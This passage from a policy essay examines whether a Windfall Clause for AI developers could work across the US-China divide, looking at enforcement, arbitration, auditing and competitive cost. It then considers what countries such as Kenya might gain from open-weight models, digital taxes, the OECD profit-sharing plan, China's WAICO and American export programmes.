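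This makes common enforcement the most important assumption. Bova and colleagues mostly assume that firms trust one another to pay, though they recognise a firm with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Two firms in California can at least expect the same courts to hear claims against both. A Chinese firm would have to trust American courts to collect from an American developer, and an American firm would have to trust Chinese courts, which answer to the Party, to collect from a Chinese one.

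Firms also know little about their foreign rivals' capabilities. Benchmarks measure released models, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds an estimated two months to the American lead because American developers often wait months to release their best models. A Chinese firm that thought the gap was smaller than it was might cut precautions to close it, even when the leader had chosen a safety level that should have made cutting them unattractive.

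The model also uses the same enmity for every pair of firms and treats their capabilities as independent. Two American developers probably mind losing to each other less than losing to a Chinese firm, and Chinese developers learn from American models, so a slower leader would slow them down too. The Chinese government isn't a player in the model, though it could stop a firm from signing or paying. Bova and colleagues leave cross-border clauses involving competitors other than firms to future research.

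Copying the model's rule that everybody must sign would be risky in practice. Suppose every American firm but no Chinese firm would sign an unconditional promise, while a conditional promise would take effect only if the Chinese firms also signed. If American firms have a 75% chance of developing transformative AI and Chinese firms have a 20% chance, the conditional promise has a higher expected payout only if the chance that all the Chinese firms sign is above 79%. If the chances are 55% and 40%, the threshold is 58%. American firms could instead promise a low rate unconditionally and a higher one if their Chinese rivals signed.

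### Whether signing is a handicap

A firm might refuse to sign because it fears falling behind rivals that haven't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the major obligations begin only once the firm has windfall profits, so the clause takes no money from research while the firm is still trying to build transformative AI.

However, such a promise would have a modest cost even before any windfall, because investors would pay less for shares in a firm that had promised away part of its future profits. If half of Anthropic's value at its listing came from the prospect of a windfall, a promise to give away 9.8% of that windfall would have made the shares worth about 5% less. The company raised $81.3 billion, so it would have raised about $4 billion less for the same number of shares.

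The concern about reinvestment is more serious, because a first windfall need not end the competition. A signatory that earned $5 trillion in profit would have about $3.56 trillion left after the gift and American federal tax. A Chinese rival with the same profit would have $4.25 trillion if it paid the 15% tax rate for high-technology firms and had not signed the Windfall Clause. The gift accounts for nearly $390 billion of the difference, and lower Chinese taxes account for $300 billion. If both firms reinvested all the remaining money in chips and research, the Chinese firm could spend 19% more every year, and its advantage would compound.

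Governments might also raise taxes sharply after a windfall. The clause applies to profits before tax, so the top windfall rate of 50% and a very high tax could together take more than a dollar of each extra dollar earned. Applying it to profits after tax would avoid this, although a country could then reduce the donation by raising its own taxes.

Another objection is that the clause could make a race worse by giving executives more power. In an ordinary company, the profits belong to a broad group of investors, and the chief executive owns a small share. If management chose where the windfall donations went, it would control money that would otherwise have gone to those investors. Anthropic's founders own about 10% of the company, which would entitle them to roughly $395 billion of a $5 trillion profit after federal tax. If they also directed the donations, they would control about $844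 billion. They couldn't spend the donated part on luxuries, but many very rich people care more about politics than luxuries.

The clause would also make losing worse. An executive at a rival firm probably owns some of the winner's shares through an index fund, and so would receive part of the windfall. The clause reduces that benefit and gives the money to causes the winner favours. The 2021 model doesn't capture this because it gives the winner and the loser the same donation enmity. In the earlier example, if the winner valued its own gifts as highly as cash and the loser's donation enmity were 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 40% to 31%.

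O'Keefe and colleagues propose an independent distributor, which largely answers the objection on paper. In practice, executives might choose the distributor's trustees or write its purposes. The best protection is for every firm to name the same beneficiaries before anyone is close to winning, so that it matters less who wins.

Both the objection and the remedy change when the developers are in different countries. Few American executives own much of a Chinese developer, so the clause would take little consolation away from them. Since Liang Wenfeng already owns about two-thirds of DeepSeek, a clause with an independent distributor would reduce his power instead of increasing it. Shared beneficiaries would be harder to agree on, since a list acceptable in both San Francisco and Beijing would probably have to leave out anything political.

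### The argument about pacing

American developers already use China's progress as a reason to limit another commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that AI companies slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He would start with outside evaluators working within each company, then seek common limits among companies in democracies, and finally attempt global coordination. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he calls a global agreement on the pace of development "unlikely". Without one, democracies would have to slow down without China, and Amodei argues that they can slow down only as much as their lead allows. He therefore wants to keep that lead "as large as possible".

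Qian found that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. She replies that if any lead might be too small, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against slowing down. This is a strong reply to people who won't name a number, but it doesn't prove that every lead is large enough.

ChinaTalk argues that slowing down would reduce the American lead less than people assume. It estimates that Chinese models trail by six or seven months and would trail by 13 or 14 if their developers couldn't follow American work. If American firms held back their models for longer, Chinese firms would have to wait longer to learn from them. Limits on the computing power American firms use for research would reduce the lead more, but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

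In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing compute. He estimates the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one and thinks it matters more than a lead of a few months in research. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore use part of its lead for safety work and still keep up. The argument depends on the compute advantage lasting, which in turn depends on the export controls.

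The China argument is much weaker against a promise to share profits, because sharing profits doesn't require a firm to slow down. Its cost in time can be estimated roughly. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, which by itself should give them a lead of 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If a lower share price left a developer with 5% less compute, it would lose about a week. After a windfall of $5 trillion, the gift would cut what the firm could spend by about 10%, which costs about two weeks. (This assumes that the relationship holds for much larger sums, and it leaves out compounding.)

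A few weeks is short compared with a six-month lead. It would matter if the lead shrank to a few weeks, but American firms would then have more reason to want Chinese firms to sign too.

A promise that costs so little might spread by example. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei on how other good practices have spread. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then usually become interested in the practice. thezvi likes the effect but suspects that some recruits say what their new employer wants to hear. The same approach might help spread a Windfall Clause among American labs, but it might work less well in China, whose labs compete much less for the same recruits.

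### A promise that both sides could check

Chinese developers would also be wary of a contract that Americans had written. *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes China Daily comparing the American firms' plans for coordination to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The newspaper did favour cooperation between the two countries on risks that neither could manage alone. Chinese firms would probably be more willing to sign if they had helped draft the clause and it didn't depend on American courts.

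A neutral governing law would help. English law often governs international contracts, but Singapore's closely related law might suit Chinese firms better because Singapore is nearer and less tied to the United States.

The contract could send disputes to private arbitrators in Singapore. The New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in more than 170 countries to enforce arbitrators' awards made in other member countries, with a few exceptions. The United States joined in 1970 and China in 1987. The distributor could therefore take a Singapore award to a court in California or Hangzhou, where the judges would not normally reconsider the merits. The two countries have no comparable treaty for court judgments, so a Delaware judgment would be harder to enforce in China.

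Both countries apply the convention only to disputes that their own law regards as commercial. A promise to give money away might not qualify, especially if the distributor had given nothing in return. The drafters could reduce this risk by making the promise part of an exchange, for example by having the distributor certify the developer's products as coming from a signatory. A payment of one dollar from the distributor would count as an exchange under English law, but it might not persuade a Chinese court that the deal was commercial.

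A court may also refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its country's public policy. Before lower courts in China refuse a foreign award, they must get approval from higher courts, and finally from the Supreme People's Court. This protects foreigners from judges who favour local companies. It would help less in a dispute over a windfall, because the Party would take an interest in the case. American judges are more independent, but the US government could still use sanctions to block a payment.

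The distributor should be outside mainland China, because Chinese law doesn't let two Chinese parties take a purely domestic dispute to foreign arbitrators. But a distributor abroad would again face the problem of currency controls. The convention partly solves this, because it also applies in the other countries where a developer has property. The distributor could try to collect from the developer's bank accounts in Singapore or its data centres in Malaysia. If a subsidiary owned these assets, it should also have signed.

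Both sides would also need profit figures they could trust. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and it reports under American accounting rules. But American inspectors didn't get full access to the Chinese firms that audit such companies until 2022, after Congress had threatened to ban the companies' shares from American exchanges. DeepSeek doesn't yet publish accounts, and once it lists in Shanghai it will report under Chinese rules. The clause would have to name one set of accounting rules for every signatory and require a yearly audit, even from private companies.

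A commenter on Bridge's post suggested that, even with honest auditing, a developer could pass the windfall to its shareholders without a dividend by buying assets from them at inflated prices. Bridge thought this would be obvious bad faith, since shareholders are unlikely to own anything worth so much. It might be less obvious at a company with one dominant owner and many related businesses, so auditors would need to examine every large deal between the developer and its owners.

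Profits are still easier to check than the pace of AI development. Amodei's plan depends on evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, and neither government is likely to let the other's experts into its leading labs. But an auditor checking profits doesn't need to see how a model works. Chinese companies need official approval before they give audit papers to foreign regulators, but the clause could require much less, such as a certificate from an auditor in each country stating the year's profit. The distributor would then have to trust the auditors, because it couldn't examine the papers itself.

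## What would reach other countries: free models, taxes and offers of help

A country with no leading developer has no company that could sign a Windfall Clause and no control over whether a foreign signatory pays. It could still gain from transformative AI if developers publish models that its people can use, if its government can tax what foreign developers earn from its residents, or if a richer government offers help. Kenya is a good test case because it produces about 0.1% of gross world product, has no developer near the frontier, and has a parliament that has already passed a tax aimed at foreign internet companies.

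### Who gains from a published model

A developer with a closed model runs it on servers it controls and sets the price. If the developer publishes the parameters, any company with enough chips can offer the same service, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. The table follows one piece of work that is worth $15 to the customer and costs $2 to run. (The numbers are invented.)

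| | Price | Customer's gain | Hosting firm's gain | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | $10.00 | $5.00 | none | $8.00 |
| Published model, no fee | $2.50 | $12.50 | $0.50 | $0 |
| Published model, $1 licence fee | $3.50 | $11.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

The total gain is $13 in each case, and publishing only changes who receives it. In practice a lower price should also raise the total, because customers would buy work worth only $4 or $5 to them.

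Kenya would keep most of the customer's gain. A Kenyan company that pays less for AI earns a higher profit, which Kenya can tax. The hosting firm's gain goes to whoever owns the data centre, often an American cloud company.

Chinese developers earn little from their models so far. In 2024 Z.ai had revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million), while OpenAI had about $3.7 billion. Z.ai has grown since, but even ten times its 2024 revenue would be about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its 2026 pace. Free hosting by rivals and a price war are two of the reasons. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) describes Chinese firms as competing aggressively on price even as their models get much bigger.

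At the end of 2025, OpenAI charged $1.75 for every million tokens sent to GPT-5.2 and $14 for every million it generated. DeepSeek charged 28 cents and 42 cents for V3.2, which was released ten days earlier and was about six months behind in capability. Both companies have since replaced these models, but the price gap still shows how much a user might save by switching.

Suppose an insurer in Nairobi uses AI to process a million claims a year, and each claim takes 100,000 tokens of documents and 20,000 tokens of output. With GPT-5.2 it would pay $175,000 for input and $280,000 for output, or $455,000 in all. With V3.2 it would pay $36,400 and save about $419,000.

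The weaker model would probably make more mistakes. If it mishandled two more claims in every hundred, and each took $5 of an employee's time, the insurer would lose $100,000 of the saving. In a country where that time cost $20, the insurer would lose nearly all the saving. So cheap, slightly worse models are worth most where wages are low, as long as somebody notices the mistakes.

Usage figures make Chinese developers look more successful than their revenues do. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that the phone maker Xiaomi accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within a year of releasing its first model. If Xiaomi's tokens cost a twentieth as much as everyone else's, that fifth would bring in only about 1% of the money. This is good for Kenya, because most of the revenue that developers forgo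 stays with their customers.

### How far behind the free models are

Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. These figures don't fit together well, because at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months. A Kenyan buyer can probably expect the best free model to be four to seven months behind the best one on sale.

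That delay matters little to many users. A hospital that gets a good diagnostic model in July instead of January loses six months of benefit once. But a Kenyan software company that competes with American firms for the same customers would be at a disadvantage every year.

American developers publish models too, but they usually leave a wider gap between what they publish and what they sell. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b two days before it released GPT-5. Epoch AI scored the free model nine points below GPT-5, a gap equal to nearly eight months of progress at the usual pace. Moonshot, by contrast, published the parameters of Kimi K2.6, its best model at the time, on the day of release.

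### Signs that Chinese developers are closing up

Chinese developers have begun to charge for their best models or to keep them closed. Moonshot requires businesses and other large-scale users of Kimi K3 to buy a commercial licence, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). The company had also stopped taking new users because it was short of computing power. Licensing suits a developer with that shortage, since hosts can serve the customers it has to turn away and pay it a fee. Goldman Sachs thinks other Chinese developers might charge cloud platforms in the same way, according to *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026). Kenyan customers would then pay somewhat more (see the last row of the table), but still much less than for a closed model.

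Alibaba has gone further and released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing its parameters. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, link this to official worries about hacking. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft would also let the ministry restrict the use abroad of language models it considers "world-leading".

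The trend isn't uniform. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August after running security reviews and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems. Thorbecke argues in the newspaper column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply of open models now but is making clear that it could. That seems right. The draft's wording matters more for a windfall than for today's models, because a Chinese model about to transform the world economy would certainly be world-leading.

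Nobody can take back a published model, though. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing tomorrow, Kenyans could keep using GLM-5.3 for as long as they liked. The benefit would shrink gradually, because the best closed models would pull ahead of it by another 14 points a year.

### Why the decisive model might stay private

A developer that gives a model away can hardly earn more than 1% of gross world product from it. To earn a windfall of $5 trillion, it would have to keep most of the value that its customers would otherwise get. Companies that publish their best models usually expect to benefit in other ways. Alibaba rents out cloud computing, Xiaomi sells phones, and younger firms hope that a good reputation will attract investors and staff.

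Publishing models also suits developers that are behind. A developer six months behind would find it hard to charge high prices for a closed model, so it gives up little by publishing, and it takes customers from the leader. If it took the lead, it would give up much more by publishing. China's developers have published their models only while they were behind, so their record of openness is weak evidence of what they would do if they were ahead.

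If a developer did publish a transformative model, it might earn no windfall. The gains would go to users, hosts and chip makers, so a Windfall Clause would collect little or nothing. Kenya would probably still do better than under the clause, because it would not have to persuade a distributor to spend money there.

Kenya would also need chips to run such a model. Z.ai planned GLM-5.5 with about three trillion parameters, which would take up about 3,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so just loading the model would take 22 chips, which means three standard servers of eight. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the 24 chips would cost $720,000. A large university could buy that many, but a service for the whole country might need thousands, so most Kenyans would use the model through a foreign host.

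The American government could make those hosts harder to find. Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that officials in Washington were considering whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models within the United States. Such restrictions would not apply to a Kenyan company that ran a model itself, but they might stop American cloud companies from offering the models.

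Kenya currently gets more free capability from Chinese developers than from American ones. The difference would probably be much smaller if either country's developers were about to earn a windfall. A leading Chinese developer would have the same commercial reason as an American one to keep its model closed, and the Chinese government is already drafting rules that would require this.

### What Kenya could tax

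Countries mostly tax the profits of resident companies. Under the usual tax treaty, another country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, meaning a fixed place of business such as an office, a factory or its own servers. Even then, it may tax only the profit earned there. A developer can serve Kenyan customers over the internet from Virginia or Inner Mongolia without a permanent establishment in Kenya.

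Multinational companies can also partly choose where they book their profits. A subsidiary in a low-tax country can own the software and charge the rest of the company for using it. American technology companies did this for years through Ireland, and the method works best for businesses whose most valuable property is code.

The next table applies several taxes to a developer with $8 trillion in sales and $5 trillion in profit. It assumes that Kenyans account for 0.1% of the sales, or $8 billion. That is about 6% of Kenya's present output, so the assumption implies that AI has become a large part of what Kenyans buy.

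| Tax | Basis | Kenya's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tax on profits | Only profits of a permanent establishment | $0 |
| Kenya's tax on foreign internet businesses | 3% of sales | $240 million |
| The OECD's proposed sharing of profits | 30% tax on Kenya's share | $315 million |
| Value added tax | 16% of sales | Up to $1.28 billion |

Value added tax raises the most revenue, but it does little to share the windfall, because Kenyan customers would probably pay it through higher prices and many businesses could claim it back.

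Kenya's special tax on foreign internet businesses treats 10% of their Kenyan sales as profit and taxes that at 30%, so they pay 3% of sales however profitable they are. A developer with the margins in this example would make $5 billion in profit from Kenyans and pay less than 5% of it in tax.

Britain charges a digital services tax of 2%, and France one of 3%, on the local revenue that large internet companies earn from businesses such as search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. These taxes generally don't cover subscriptions to AI models, though they might cover a chatbot that people use as a search engine. Either country would have to widen its tax to be sure of reaching an AI developer.

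Taxing an American developer this way could also provoke the US government. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. Digital services taxes apply to Chinese companies on the same terms, but Beijing has not campaigned against them as Washington has. Kenya might still hesitate to tax a Chinese developer, because it owes China billions of dollars for its railway.

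### The profit-sharing plan that stalled

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has worked out a plan that would give customers' countries a share of very large profits. It would cover companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10%. Customers' countries would divide the right to tax a quarter of the profit above that margin, roughly in proportion to sales. If a company has sales $S$ and profit $P$, the amount they could tax is

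$$0.25\,(P - 0.1S)$$

For the developer in the example, this comes to $1.05 trillion. At an average tax rate of 25%, governments would collect about $260 billion a year, over half of what the Windfall Clause would bring. Some of it would go to the developer's own country, because some of the customers are there. Kenya would probably have to give up its present tax on internet businesses, and its share would be only $75 million more than that tax would raise.

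The plan is unlikely to take effect. The OECD published the treaty text in 2023, and at least 30 countries that together hold 600 of 999 points must ratify it. The points depend on where the affected companies have their headquarters. The United States has 486, so the treaty cannot take effect without US ratification. In January 2025 Trump declared that the OECD agreements had no force in the United States.

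The United Nations is negotiating another treaty, partly because African governments thought rich countries had too much influence at the OECD. One of its protocols would deal with taxing services sold across borders, the problem Kenya faces. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, but China voted for the treaty's terms of reference. The treaty could still help Kenya tax a Chinese developer without the United States, if China accepted the final text.

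### A minimum tax that ignores customers

The OECD did create a minimum tax, under which large multinational groups should pay at least 15% in every country where they earn profits. If a group pays less somewhere, that country has the first right to charge the difference. If it doesn't, the parent company's country may, followed by other countries where the group has staff and physical assets.

A country's right to tax a developer's profits does not depend on how many customers the developer has there. Kenya could have millions of users of an American model and collect no tax on the developer's profits if the developer had no office or data centre there.

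In January 2026 almost 150 countries agreed to treat American multinationals differently. Under this "side-by-side" arrangement, other countries can still charge a minimum tax on profits that an American group books on their own territory. They can no longer charge one on its profits in the United States or in third countries. An American developer can pay as little as about 14% at home on profits from foreign customers, thanks to a discount for exporters. If its entire $5 trillion profit qualified, the gap up to 15% would be $50 billion, which no foreign government could collect. (The earlier examples used the full American rate of 21%.)

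Chinese multinationals don't have the same exemption, so a Chinese windfall looks easier to tax from abroad. Suppose Alibaba's mainland subsidiaries earned $5 trillion and paid only 10% in tax, as key software enterprises can. That would be $250 billion less than the 15% minimum. But Alibaba holds its mainland businesses partly through companies in Hong Kong, which adopted the minimum tax in 2025 and would be well placed to collect most of the difference. The Chinese government could also adopt its own minimum tax and collect all of it.

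The minimum tax applies only to multinational groups, so a developer with no subsidiaries or branches abroad would be exempt. Kenya would gain almost nothing from the tax whether DeepSeek or Anthropic earned the windfall. Which company earned it would matter mainly to countries where a developer has large offices or data centres.

### China's new organisation

President Xi Jinping has made sharing AI part of China's foreign policy. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. By November the agreement had 38 signatories, and it took effect on the 26th, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем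 Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that none of the original 29 came from the G7 or the European Union.

The members' stated aim is for AI to be safe, fair and beneficial to all humanity (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). They plan to exchange experience and technology, coordinate national strategies, and run joint research and education projects. These activities could be useful to Kenya, but they don't include a claim on any developer's profits, and no large fund for poorer members is publicly known.

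Xi's most specific promise was 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. If about 130 countries shared them equally, each would get seven or eight places a year. At a guessed $10,000 per place, including travel and several weeks of teaching, the programme would cost $50 million. One year's payment under the Windfall Clause in the earlier example would be nearly 10,000 times as much. Well-chosen trainees could still matter a good deal in a country with few AI engineers, especially if they learned to run the free models at home.

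Xi also promised to support open-source AI and to provide AI as an "international public good", The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* reports. China has delivered far more on open-source AI than on its other promises, because its open models already exist and anyone can download them. However, private companies paid for most of the work on them, and the government has since proposed restricting exports of the best models.

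Some members want more than training. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for all countries to have fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). Computing power would be harder for China to supply than models, because Huawei can't make enough chips even for Chinese customers. Sending cash would be no easier, because large payments abroad need the government's approval.

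### The American offer

The United States mostly offers to sell its AI to other countries. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies put together packages of chips, data centres, models and software, and the government helps to sell the packages it selects. This help can include diplomacy and loans or guarantees from agencies such as the Export-Import Bank.

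The order itself didn't set aside any money, and countries would have to repay any loans. If Kenya borrowed $500 million for a data centre at 5% over ten years, it would repay about $65 million a year, and much of the $500 million would go to American suppliers. Kenya would get computing power on its own soil, which free Chinese models can't provide. If the developer owned the data centre instead, it would probably have a permanent establishment that Kenya could tax, but only on the modest profit that the building and its machines earned.

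The American government also leads Pax Silica, a group of countries seeking secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. Membership may help a country get chips, but the group exists to protect supply chains, not to distribute profits.

American chip policy partly works against the export programme. November's licensing rule for chips covers countries including Indonesia and Brazil, both founding members of WAICO. A government that wanted to buy American systems might reasonably wonder whether it could get replacements in five years.

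If the windfall were American, Kenya could expect offers of credit and equipment. If it were Chinese, Kenya could expect training and perhaps cheap access to models, but fewer chips. Neither government has promised foreigners a share of the profits.

### What Washington and Beijing talk about

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later they announced a permanent dialogue. Both promised to exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of AI, which the White House called "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese government kept the usual term (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

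The word "benefits" could cover who gets them, but the publicly known topics are nearly all about risk. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* listed hacking, biological weapons, out-of-control AI agents, military use and mass surveillance as topics. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

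The main result of the November meeting was also about safety. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That agreement was not in any written statement after the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Nothing made public in September or November covers whether the two countries would share profits with each other or anyone else.

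A bargain on profits also seems a long way off. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks even a treaty to limit dangerous AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, even though both governments have an obvious interest in avoiding a disaster. They have much less reason to give money to third countries, which aren't part of the negotiations.

Shortly before the November meeting, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so he is unlikely to accept. Developing countries can therefore use WAICO to press China to share any windfall from AI, but they have no similar forum for pressing the United States to do the same.
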